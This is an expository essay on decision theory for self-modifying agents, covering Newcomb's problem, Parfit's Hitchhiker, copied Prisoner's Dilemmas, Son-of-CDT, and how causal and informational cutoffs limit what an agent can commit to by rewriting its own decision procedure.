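# Causal and informational cutoffs on what a self-modifying agent can commit to

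## What does it mean for an agent to commit itself by rewriting its own decision procedure?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Most of its textbook problems involve a single choice, but some agents can also change how they will choose later. A computer program might edit its own source code, and a person can do something weaker by cultivating a habit. Philosophers call the strong form binding, which *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) defines as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to some future plan. An agent that rewrites its own decision procedure binds itself in this sense. How much it gains depends heavily on timing, since a rewrite that would have earned a large sum at one moment can look like a pure loss an hour later.

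### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes and a being whose predictions the agent has every reason to trust. The being has often predicted the agent's choices correctly and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being makes its prediction before the agent chooses.

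| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In this literature, a predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* suggests that examining the agent's brain a few hours before the choice might be enough. The scan is the moment when the predictor collects the information about the agent on which it bases its forecast. If the predictor examines the agent at 7 a.m. and computes its forecast at 7:45, and the agent chooses at 8, the scan happened at 7, because that is when the predictor collected the information.

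Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. By 8 a.m. the closed box is either full or empty. If p is the agent's probability that it is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so the CDT agent takes both whatever p is.

David Lewis's version of the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out beside several others, makes the holding-fixed explicit. The expected utility of an act A is

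EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about which of the outcomes that matter to the agent its present act can influence, and in what way. The probability of each K stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two of them, one with a full box and one with an empty box.

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the option that would be the best news, given what it already knows. It weights each outcome by the probability of that outcome conditional on the act. Learning that it will take only one box is excellent news about what that box contains. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and both are worth $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one. If it values every dollar equally, it makes the same choice whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

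Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of theories that includes functional and timeless decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm. The forecast and the choice at 8 a.m. both depend on that output, so the agent treats them as changing together and takes one box. LDT is less developed than its rivals because, according to Arbital, nobody has a general procedure for working out what would follow if an algorithm's output were different.

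When critics object that agents who follow CDT end up poorer, its defenders reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. This dispute has gone on since 1969 and is about what to do at 8 a.m., but there is much less to disagree about at 6:30.

### Before the scan and after it

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 6:30. It can install the instruction "take only the closed box" or leave its procedure alone. The scan at 7 will detect whichever procedure is there, so the rewrite is a cause of the prediction, and CDT takes that effect into account. If the predictor never errs, rewriting leads to $1,000,000 and leaving the procedure alone leads to $1,000. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to commit itself at this stage should do so. A causal theorist can agree without abandoning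 CDT by holding that it is rational to acquire the disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Their example is CDT in Newcomb's problem.

If the opportunity comes at 7:30 instead, the scan is already over. The agent has the same goals, tools and available rewrite, and it has learned nothing new about the closed box. But for every value of p, installing the one-box instruction now loses exactly $1,000, so the CDT agent declines, takes both boxes at 8 and finds the closed one empty.

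The scan at 7 captured the procedure that decides, at 7:30, whether to rewrite itself, so a competent predictor will have worked out that decision too. An agent of the kind that rewrites itself at 7:30 would therefore find the million waiting. The CDT agent can know all this and still see no reason to act on it, because nothing it does at 7:30 causes what the scan recorded at 7.

The effect does not require a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a CDT agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, a machine copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 the agent prefers to become a cooperator,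 because the copy will inherit the change. At time 3 it prefers not to, because a rewrite made after the copying, like one made after the scan in Newcomb's problem, can no longer affect what the other party does.

### Why an agent would want to bind its later self

EDT and LDT agents take one box in the original Newcomb's problem without rewriting their decision procedures. EDT agents do need a rewrite in some other problems, which are easier to identify using the idea of a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent will do after each observation it might make. Demski and colleagues write a policy as a function from observations to actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two choices differ once the agent learns something before acting.

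In Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Arbital also discusses, an agent is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift into town in return for a promise of $1,000 on arrival, which no court would enforce. The agent values its life at $1,000,000 and places no value on keeping promises for their own sake. In the desert, CDT and EDT agents would both judge a policy of paying in town to be worth having, but both would refuse to pay once they got there. For the CDT agent, paying no longer causes anything good. The EDT agent already knows that it is safe, so it would learn from refusing only that the driver had misjudged it. The driver predicts the refusal and leaves the agent in the desert.

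So an agent can distrust its later self for two different reasons, even when they share all the same goals. The later self may come causally after the scan or the copying, too late to bring about the useful effect. Or it may know more, and no longer care about an outcome that it has learned did not happen.

Both are forms of dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the choice it now wants its later self to make differs from the choice its later self will make by following the same decision procedure. (Some writers use the term more narrowly, for an agent that adopts a plan and then breaks it.) The familiar examples involve shifting tastes, as when someone weights rewards more and more steeply as the rewards draw near, but dynamic inconsistency can also arise without them. Meacham considers only agents who revise their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same values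 and expect to follow their own decision theory without lapses, and finds that both CDT and EDT still sometimes rank the choices another rule recommends above the ones they recommend themselves. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* concludes that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves.

### Planning around a later self, or holding it to a plan

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and still get home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses his case to distinguish several ways of handling a series of choices. A naive Ulysses assumes he will stick to his course, sails unrestrained, and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at each later point and treats those predictions as facts to plan around, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself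 tied to the mast. A resolute chooser, in suitable conditions, sticks to the plan that looked best at the outset. According to the entry, Ulysses does not meet those conditions because the song changes what he wants, so even a resolute Ulysses would ask to be tied up. The hitchhiker, whose tastes stay the same, is a better candidate for resolute choice, and a resolute hitchhiker would pay in town.

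Resolute choice would be the best of these if anyone could manage it. The entry objects that it is hard to say what it would mean to choose against one's own all-things-considered preferences. If an agent cares about honouring its plans, that concern should already be counted among its preferences. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind later "choice points" at which the agent is not really free to choose.

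The decision to rewrite is a sophisticated choice. At 6:30 the CDT agent foresees that it would take both boxes at 8, so it rewrites itself to take only one. The successor, meaning the agent that results from the rewrite, then behaves as a resolute chooser would, but without inner struggle, because its procedure no longer uses the preferences that would have led it to take both boxes. Schwarz describes such a successor as an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything, whereas the encyclopedia's entry on CDT treats one-boxing from a cultivated disposition as still freely chosen. This disagreement doesn't affect the payoffs, because the predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether or not the agent does it freely.

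A sophisticated chooser that cannot rewrite itself is much worse off. It can foresee that it will refuse to pay the driver, and perhaps offer a wristwatch up front, but it cannot make itself keep a promise to pay later.

Philosophers also dispute whether an agent's ability to bind itself excuses its original decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that some situations exploit rational agents who cannot bind themselves, and that this inability is not a defect in their rationality. Meacham answers that adding the option to bind creates a different decision problem, so saying that the agent would have done well if it could bind itself only means that it would have done well in that other problem. That seems right, and it means that a CDT agent's success at 6:30 doesn't vindicate its choice at 8.

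Binding itself can also leave an agent worse off. Schwarz imagines a demon who predicts what an agent would do in Newcomb's problem. In a separate game with the same two boxes, the demon puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the agent would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, so agents who had bound themselves to one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and the rest get $1,001,000. A reader objected that people face Newcomb-like situations whenever someone decides whether to trust them, and hardly ever meet such demons. This is plausible as a claim about human life, but it relies on the same point, that an agent can judge a rewrite only by its beliefs about what it will face.

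### Two cutoffs and three dates

This analysis of what a rewrite can achieve idealises rewriting throughout, assuming that it carries no penalty, always works, and produces a result that any predictor scanning the agent afterwards can read. Demski and colleagues build much of this into their formal model, where a self-modifying action forces particular responses to particular observations, is certain to succeed, and cannot alter an action the agent has already taken. They also assume that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it finally produces, so rewriting itself brings no penalty or reward.

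The model pairs every real self-modification with a sham that looks identical from outside, such as a robot pretending to apply a soldering iron to its own circuits. If a sham could fool the predictor, the CDT agent at 6:30 would prefer it and collect $1,001,000. The agent has to go through with the rewrite only if the predictor can tell the difference. Actual self-modification is risky and hard to verify, but setting those problems aside shows what would still hold an agent back if its tools were perfect.

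Two limits remain on what an agent can commit to by rewriting its decision procedure. The first is the causal cutoff: an agent that compares policies by their effects holds fixed anything the self-modification does not affect. The second is the informational cutoff: an agent that compares policies using its present beliefs gives no weight to possibilities it ruled out before the self-modification.

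The causal cutoff is what stops the CDT agent at 7:30, and it can cover an agent's whole existence. Meacham considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born, so that no rewrite comes early enough to influence it. The informational cutoff shows up once the hitchhiker reaches town. Hand it perfect rewriting tools there and it will still see no point in installing a policy of paying, since being left in the desert is no longer among the things that might happen to it. (An updateless agent, which chooses by the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief, would pay.)

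The result in each case therefore depends on when the scan takes place, when the agent learns the relevant fact, and when it modifies itself. If it rewrites itself at 6:30, before the scan and before any news about the box, neither cutoff applies. At 7:30, after the scan but with the lid still shut, only the causal cutoff applies. If the agent instead learns the fact, then rewrites itself before the scan, the rewrite can still influence the predictor, but the agent may have already stopped counting the outcome that would have made the rewrite worthwhile.

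## Why does a causal agent leave earlier predictions and commitments untouched?

A CDT agent treats rewriting itself as one more act and asks what the act would cause, so Lewis's formula carries over to the choice of a policy with little change. Let π be a policy the agent could adopt at time t. Some features of the world are causally downstream of adopting it, meaning that the adoption could influence them, and the rest are not. Let k be a complete hypothesis about the features that are not downstream, and let e be one way the downstream features might turn out. The causal value of adopting π at t is

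V_t(π) = Σ_k P_t(k) × Σ_e P_t(e | k, do(adopt π)) × U(k, e)

P_t is the agent's probability at time t, and U is how much it values the resulting world. "Do" marks an intervention, which means the agent makes the adoption happen rather than just learning of it.

The causal cutoff comes from the term P_t(k), which does not depend on π. Everything that is not downstream of the adoption therefore keeps its present probability, whichever policy the agent is considering. An EDT agent would use P_t(k | adopt π) instead, so its opinion of an old forecast can change with the policy it is considering. An LDT agent would use the probability that k would have if its algorithm's output were π.

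Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, answers a question closely related to how much a rewrite must influence a forecast to be worthwhile. A policymaker can set the decision theory that a whole population follows, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory would leave people best off in Newcomb's problem. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which moving people from a two-boxing theory to a one-boxing theory lowers the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The move gains z × Δ on average and costs x, so it is worthwhile when Δ is greater than x/z. With the usual sums, that threshold is 0.001.

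An agent that rewrites itself carries out the same intervention on a population of one. Before the scan, a CDT agent will rewrite itself even if the predictor would detect the change only one time in five hundred. But if the rewrite has no effect on the forecast, Δ is zero and the agent won't give up $1,000 for it, however accurate the predictor is.

### The copied Prisoner's Dilemma

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a machine copies the agent before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell in the table below gives the agent's payoff.

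| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The chances to rewrite come at times 1 and 3, with the copying in between and the game at time 4.

At time 1 the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. The rewrite must also change how the agent decides about later rewrites. If it changed only the move at time 4, the agent and its copy would still use CDT at time 3, and both would rewrite themselves to defect.

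Suppose the agent missed its chance at time 1. At time 3 it assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating, and nothing it does will change p. Cooperating is worth 2p. Defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth exactly 1 more for every p, so the agent does not modify itself. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

This calculation is correct when an outside programmer edits only one of the two machines. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who can change an agent's code after the copying should make it defect, because the other machine will do whatever it was going to do anyway. A CDT agent at time 3 treats its own rewrite as though it were that kind of outside edit. But both machines are rewriting themselves with the same program, so neither will switch unless the other does.

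The copy doesn't have to be exact. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that will make the same move 90% of the time, and the payoffs support this, since cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. If the copying causes the match, a CDT agent at time 1 would agree, and it would install cooperation for any match rate above 75%. At time 3, however, it would defect even if a match were guaranteed.

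The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but what Soares and Fallenstein call its "optimization target" changes. This target combines the agent's preferences with its method of working out what would happen under each option. At time 1 the agent compares futures that branch at time 1 and contain different copies. At time 3 it compares futures that branch later and all contain the same copy. A CDT agent that foresees this change will give something up to prevent it. It will rewrite itself so that it is permanently bound to do whatever would have been best according to the comparison it can make now. It will then do well in predictor and copying problems that begin after the rewrite, but as badly as before in those that have already begun.

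### What the agent turns itself into at 7 a.m.

Arbital describes a case in which the time of the rewrite is fixed and the time of the scan varies. An agent starts out using CDT and gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. At 9 a.m. a predictor forecasts what it will do in Newcomb's problem. At 7, the agent wants its successor to take one box if the forecast is based on a scan taken at 8, but both boxes if the scan was taken at 6. Likewise, the successor should cooperate with a selfish clone made after 7 and defect against one made before 7, even though the older clone also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 and becomes the same kind of agent.

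One rule covers the problems the agent will meet, so it doesn't need a list of them. Logical decision theorists call the resulting successor Son-of-CDT, and Arbital describes it as using LDT about correlations formed after 7 a.m. and CDT about correlations formed before. A correlation here is a link between what the agent does and what something else does, such as the link created by a scan or a cloning. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same agent as acting as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation.

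The cutoff stays at 7 permanently. If the successor builds further agents at noon, they too will care whether the original rewrite at 7 causally influenced what a predictor knows about them. This is sensible by the successor's own standards. Moving the cutoff forward to noon would lose it the million whenever a predictor had scanned it at 10. Moving the cutoff back to 6 would cost it $1,000 whenever a predictor had scanned it at 6, without gaining anything that the rewrite at 7 could have caused.

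A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself can end up paying to undo its own precautions. In Arbital's illustration, the agent knows the predictor is coming and pays $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the prediction, if someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100, the agent pays that too. By its own calculations, it should be willing to spend up to $999,000 on the threat and then up to $1,000 to remove it, whereas Son-of-CDT has no need to pay for either.

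### Why foreseeing the rewrite does not help

A causal agent rewriting itself at 7 has no reason to start taking one box with a predictor that scanned it at 6. The predictor can foresee the rewrite, but the rewrite cannot causally affect a prediction based on the earlier scan.

At 7 a.m., the agent could write either of two successors. The first always takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The second also takes one box, unless the scan came before 7, in which case it takes both. If a predictor with a 6 a.m. scan fills the closed box with probability p, then against that predictor the first successor is worth $1,000,000 × p and the second is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

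The agent can infer p from what it expects to do. If it is sure it will write the exception, it can infer that the predictor knew this, so p is 0. The successor without the exception is then worth nothing, and the one with it is worth $1,000. If the agent is sure it will leave the exception out, p is 1 and the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The exception adds $1,000 in both cases, so an agent that expected to leave it out would have a reason to write it. The only expectation it can settle on is that it will write the exception, which means the box is empty.

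This depends on the agent being able to make its commitment conditional on when it was scanned. If its only choices were to remain a CDT agent or to take one box in every case, it might well choose the latter. By its own reckoning, it would lose $1,000 on each problem with an early scan, but a single problem with a later scan would make up for hundreds of those losses. The agent could end up richer with only these two options than with the ability to set conditions.

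The agent may also doubt that the forecast is out of its reach. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the idea that an agent facing a predictor might be a simulation run by that predictor. If so, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. An agent that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated will expect $499,500 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

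The same argument applies to the rewrite. A predictor that scans the agent at 6 and simulates it forward must also simulate its decision at 7 about what to become. An agent at 7 that thinks it may be the simulated one has a causal reason to leave the exception out, provided it cares what the real agent ends up with. The causal cutoff remains, but the agent's choice may now affect the forecast. How well this works as a general repair is less clear. Cooper and colleagues find that it can recover the policy that looks best in advance for a wide range of predictors. They also describe cases where the predictor's response jumps abruptly as the agent's policy changes, and no reasonable assignment of beliefs about being simulated always makes the policy that looks best in advance acceptable to CDT.

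### Causal order and clock time

The formula separates things by whether the adoption can influence them, not by when they happen. "Before 7 a.m." is a convenient shorthand, but the adoption also can't influence many things that happen after it.

Suppose a predictor took a complete snapshot of the agent at 6:59, before the rewrite. At 9:00 it could base its prediction either on the successor's observed behaviour since the rewrite or on a calculation from the snapshot. Even if both methods gave exactly the same prediction, son-of-CDT would take one box if the predictor used the observed behaviour and two if it used the snapshot, because only the behaviour is an effect of the rewrite.

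Even a scan taken after 7 may be unaffected by the rewrite, depending on what it measures. Sjölander distinguishes predictors that rely on facts such as age, sex and education from those that also use eye movements, body language or neural activity, which a person's decision theory could affect. A predictor who at 8 looked up the agent's date of birth would learn nothing that the rewrite had changed. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who goes by the agent's DNA, and observe that committing to one-box at any time after birth does not change the prediction. They add that someone could in principle adopt a standpoint before the birth and imagine intervening on the genes, in which case CDT favours one-boxing. So "the policy that CDT would have chosen in advance" has no definite meaning until someone specifies when the choice is made.

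Being far from an event limits a CDT agent in the same way as rewriting itself too late. If the agent rewrites itself at 7, it can't affect anything ten light-years away for the next ten years, so it holds all of that fixed even though most of it hasn't happened yet. The same limit can apply if two machines from different planets meet long after both have finished rewriting themselves, and play a Prisoner's Dilemma without being able to read each other's code. If the other machine reached its choice through its own reasoning, Son-of-CDT still defects, because the CDT agent's rewrite didn't cause that choice. An LDT agent might cooperate if it thought the two of them reasoned sufficiently alike.

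Suppose two colleagues who both accept CDT meet to discuss Newcomb's problem, and one persuades the other that they should commit now to taking one box. The commitment should cover a predictor who has read a transcript of the conversation, because their decision will appear in it. One of them wrote an agenda beforehand, outlining how the persuading was to go. The agenda will read the same whatever they decide, so they see no advantage in covering a predictor who has seen only the agenda, even if the predictor finds it a week after the meeting.

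The causal answer sounds like common sense here because an agenda is poor evidence of how a meeting will end. If a predictor's forecast is no better than chance, an LDT agent will take both boxes too. Causal and LDT agents would disagree only if the agenda revealed something about the outcome. If it revealed the outcome as reliably as source code reveals what a program will do, the case would be Newcomb's problem with an agenda in place of a brain scan, and the causal answer would be just as controversial as it is there.

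### Would a CDT agent not simply build an LDT agent?

Some readers have found Arbital's description hard to believe. They object that a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can hand control to any successor it likes, will build an agent that uses LDT about everything rather than Son-of-CDT. The full LDT agent will do better, since it will find the box full even when the scan came before 7, and will turn the extra money into paperclips. The CDT agent can get this result only by building the LDT agent.

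Against an accurate predictor with a 6 a.m. scan, the kind of agent that builds a full LDT successor ends up with $1,000,000, and the kind that builds Son-of-CDT ends up with $1,000. But the CDT agent compares what each act of building would cause, not how each kind of agent fares, and it holds fixed its present probabilities for what the box contains. On that comparison, the full LDT successor earns $1,000 less than Son-of-CDT in every problem with an early scan, and the two do equally well in problems with a later scan. The CDT agent therefore judges Son-of-CDT to be never worse and sometimes better.

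CDT provides no basis for distinguishing between binding oneself and choosing a successor, so it gives an agent that refuses to bind itself no separate grounds for picking the successor with the better record. An agent that changes over time can be thought of as a series of agents, each choosing the next, and CDT gives no special weight to acts that happen inside the agent. The agent judges writing a program onto a second machine and overwriting its own code in the same way, by their effects.

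The objection does succeed if launching a successor causes the predictor to scan again and make a new prediction. Launching an LDT successor then causes the box to be filled. But in that version the scan that matters happens after the rewrite, so Son-of-CDT would also have taken one box.

There is better reason to doubt that the description is complete. Arbital presents it as what logical decision theorists think the algorithm works out to in general, and LDT still lacks a full formal statement. The description also assumes that other parties respond only to how the agent behaves. Arbital elsewhere imagines a predictor who fills the box only for agents that choose an option because it comes first in alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected to meet enough predictors like that, and had not yet been scanned by them, would turn itself into an alphabetical chooser.

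### A loss of control or a loss of interest

The cutoff can also be described in terms of what the agent cares about. Suppose the value of a world is the sum of two parts, one for the features the rewrite can influence and one for the features it can't. The second part adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it didn't care about the features the rewrite can't influence.

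On this reading, a CDT agent stops acting for the sake of more and more of the world as time passes, because more of it falls outside the agent's causal future. Rewriting itself at 7 prevents further loss, because the successor keeps acting for the sake of everything that was still in the agent's causal future then. The rewrite doesn't recover what was lost before 7, because that would require the agent to give up $1,000 it still acts to obtain for the sake of a box it no longer acts to fill.

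Saying that the agent loses interest misdescribes its preferences, since a CDT agent taking both boxes would still much prefer to find the closed one full. Soares and Fallenstein's version avoids this mistake and predicts the same choices, because it keeps the agent's preferences fixed and changes the comparisons it makes. Still, the idea of lost interest makes it easier to see why greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein argue that intelligent agents have reason to get better at hitting their existing target, but by default no reason to exchange it for another. A more intelligent CDT agent will therefore write a better Son-of-CDT but keep the same cutoff date.

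### Three kinds of commitment

Besides predictions, an agent may face commitments that others made earlier, such as a seller's decision on a price or a rival's binding commitment to fight over territory. How the agent should regard such a commitment depends on what information about the agent, if any, went into it.

| What the other party's commitment rests on | CDT agent considering a rewrite | EDT or LDT agent considering a rewrite |
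|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | Takes it as given | Takes it as given |
| A scan made before the rewrite | Takes it as given | Expects it to vary with the policy it adopts |
| A scan made after the rewrite | Rewrites itself to influence it | Expects it to vary with the policy it adopts |

(The entries for EDT assume that the agent hasn't yet learned what the other party decided.)

Causal and non-causal reasoners disagree only about commitments based on a scan of the agent made before it rewrites itself. They agree about unconditional commitments. If a vending machine charges everyone $2, for example, no policy the buyer could adopt will lower the price or be evidence that it is lower. They also agree that the rewrite is worth making when the other party has yet to scan the agent. Anyone who keeps an old copy of the agent's code can make a commitment based on the earlier scan at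 any later date, which makes Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem possible. Whether the agent is right to treat such commitments as fixed is a separate dispute.

An agent can't always tell which sort of commitment it is facing. A seller who refuses to bargain may look like the vending machine even if she adopted the refusal because she had studied this buyer and predicted that he would give in. In that case her commitment rests on a scan, and a buyer who would not have given in might have met a more flexible seller.

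The agent may also not know when a scan took place. Suppose that at 7 it is deciding what its successor should do in a Newcomb's problem where nobody reveals the date of the scan. The probability that the scan comes after the rewrite is q. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one box gains $999,000 if the scan comes after the rewrite and loses $1,000 if it came before. The average gain is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000, which is positive whenever q is above 0.001. This is the same as Sjölander's threshold, with q in place of the strength of the causal effect. So a successor that doesn't know the date will nearly always take one box. If the scan took place at 6, an accurate predictor will have foreseen that choice and filled the box, and the successor gets a million dollars that it would have missed had it known the date.

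## Why can an agent not commit on behalf of possibilities it has already ruled out?

Knowing the date of a scan can cost a successor money. Knowledge can also hurt an agent when it rewrites itself, because the agent rates each policy by its beliefs at that time. This affects EDT agents as much as CDT agents, even though EDT agents don't treat old forecasts as fixed.

The evidential value of adopting a policy π at time t is

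W_t(π) = Σ_k P_t(k | adopt π) × Σ_e P_t(e | k, adopt π) × U(k, e)

The symbols mean the same as in the causal formula. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) writes both theories in this form for single acts, and the two formulas differ only in the weight on k.

EDT and CDT agents both start from P_t, and that is where the informational cutoff comes from. P_t is the agent's original probability function P_0 after it has conditioned on E_t, everything it has learned by time t:

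P_t(k) = P_0(k | E_t)

If E_t excludes k, then P_t(k) is 0. Conditioning on the adoption can't raise it, so P_t(k | adopt π) is also 0 for every policy the agent thinks it might adopt. The agent therefore gives zero weight to how much good a policy would have done in k.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find the same shared step in agents that act many times. Their model has a hidden state, which stands for whatever the agent can't observe, such as the contents of a closed box. The CDT agent weights each hidden state by its probability given the history so far. One EDT agent conditions on both the history and its next action, and another conditions on the history and its whole future policy. If the agent is certain of the hidden state from the start, CDT and the next-action version of EDT always agree, because the action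 can't change the agent's belief about that state.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden describes two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power. Both might benefit from a deal in which whoever gains power helps the other, but they can make that deal only before they learn who gained it.

Suppose Alice and Bob will draw lots at 8 a.m. with even odds. Helping costs the winner $10 and is worth $100 to the loser. At 7 a.m., Bob copies Alice's code. If he wins, he will run the copy to find out whether she would have helped him had she won, and he will help her only if so.

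Alice uses EDT and can rewrite herself at 7:30. The copy contains the procedure that is now making this decision, so she expects it to decide as she does. She adopts the policy "help if I win" because it is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, while leaving herself unchanged is worth $0. Without the policy, she would refuse to help after winning, and the copy would reveal that.

Now suppose her first chance to make the same rewrite comes at 8:30, after she has heard that she won. She now gives a win for Bob probability zero under every policy, so the rewrite is worth −$10 to her and she declines it.

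### A missing motive

Alice can make the rewrite at 8:30. She remembers giving each result a probability of one half, and she could write a successor that keeps using those probabilities forever. But she now believes that this successor would give Bob $10 and gain her nothing, so she has no motive to write it, and a better memory or a faster processor wouldn't give her one.

She might still find a motive somewhere else. If she expects to meet people later who will treat her better for having helped Bob, she has a reason to help him, but that reason comes from possibilities that are still open. (Whether she should honour the older beliefs on principle is a separate dispute.)

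The cutoff applies only to what Alice has already learned. An agent that rewrites itself at time t has reason to make its successor updateless relative to the agent's beliefs at t. The successor can still observe the world and form accurate opinions about it, but it follows the policy that looked best at t.

Suppose Alice and Bob draw lots every day in June and settle up at the end of the month, but Alice doesn't get the tools to build a successor until the evening of the 10th. She will then build one that helps Bob for each draw it wins from the 11th onwards but refuses to help him for the draws she won in the first ten days.

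The first ten results can also affect how Alice treats the later draws, because they are evidence about whether the draw is fair. If her chance of winning is p, a policy of helping is worth $100 × (1 − p) − $10 × p per draw, which is positive as long as p is below 10/11. If she came to believe that she wins 95% of the time, she would expect to lose $4.50 per draw by helping, so she would leave that policy out of her successor.

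An agent that had been updateless since 1 June might do the same. Demski and colleagues consider a predictor who uses a coin of unknown bias, with the same $10 and $100 at stake, and lets the agent watch some test flips first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, even a fully updateless agent should estimate the bias from those flips and refuse to pay when its estimate is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the test flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. In the first case, an agent loses nothing by waiting until after the test flips to rewrite itself.

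### Two repairs and two dates

Soares and Fallenstein treat updating and causal reasoning as separate faults with separate fixes. Policy selection fixes updating by having the agent pick the best policy, then look up the action for what it has observed. Logical counterfactuals fix causal reasoning by having the agent compare options as an LDT agent does. In their examples, a causal agent that selects policies can refuse an ordinary extortionist who predicts its behaviour, but it still pays one who works from a copy of the agent made before it could rewrite itself.

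Combining the two repairs gives four kinds of reasoner. The table shows the value each would assign at 8:30, after Alice has won, to the policy of helping Bob.

| | Holds fixed whatever the adoption doesn't cause | Lets an old scan vary with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses present beliefs** | CDT now: both cutoffs (−$10) | EDT now: informational cutoff only (−$10) |
| **Uses beliefs from before the draw** | Causal agent with an earlier credence: causal cutoff only (−$5) | LDT with an early prior: neither cutoff (+$45) |

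A causal agent that uses its earlier credence still gives Bob a 50% chance of having won. It also treats whatever his copy will show as fixed, so helping costs it $10 half the time and gains it nothing. LDT avoids both cutoffs only because it uses the early prior. An LDT agent that conditioned on the news before choosing would decline, as EDT does.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection does better wherever it disagrees with conditioning on what one has seen, because an agent selecting a policy can always select ordinary conditioning. That is true on average, judged by the agent's earlier beliefs, but if Alice wins, she still ends up $10 poorer by helping than by refusing.

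A CDT Alice at 8:30 might try to escape both cutoffs by asking what she would have wanted to adopt at 6:30. The answer is to help Bob, at a value of $45. Although she appears to have reached it by purely causal reasoning, her question moves back both the date of her beliefs and the date of the imagined rewrite. Varying the two dates separately gives four values for a causal reasoner.

| | Imagined rewrite at 6:30 | Imagined rewrite at 8:30 |
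|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs of 6:30** | +$45 | −$5 |
| **Beliefs of 8:30** | −$10 | −$10 |

A rewrite at 6:30 would have changed the copy Bob made at 7, but the copy matters only if Bob might have won, and by her 8:30 beliefs Alice is certain he didn't. If she uses her 6:30 beliefs but rewrites at 8:30, she still thinks he could have won, but it is too late to change the copy. She gets the $45 only if she rewrites at 6:30 and uses her beliefs from that time.

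Theories that appeal to an earlier standpoint often implicitly move both the informational and the causal cutoff. Isaacs and Levinstein describe one called cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made predictions about it. At that point the agent has learned very little and can still influence nearly every later scan. If its later choices turn out well, that alone doesn't show whether the early beliefs or the early date of the binding made the difference.

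### Paying not to know

An agent that foresees the informational cutoff can rewrite itself before it learns the information. If it has no way to do that, it may try to avoid learning the information.

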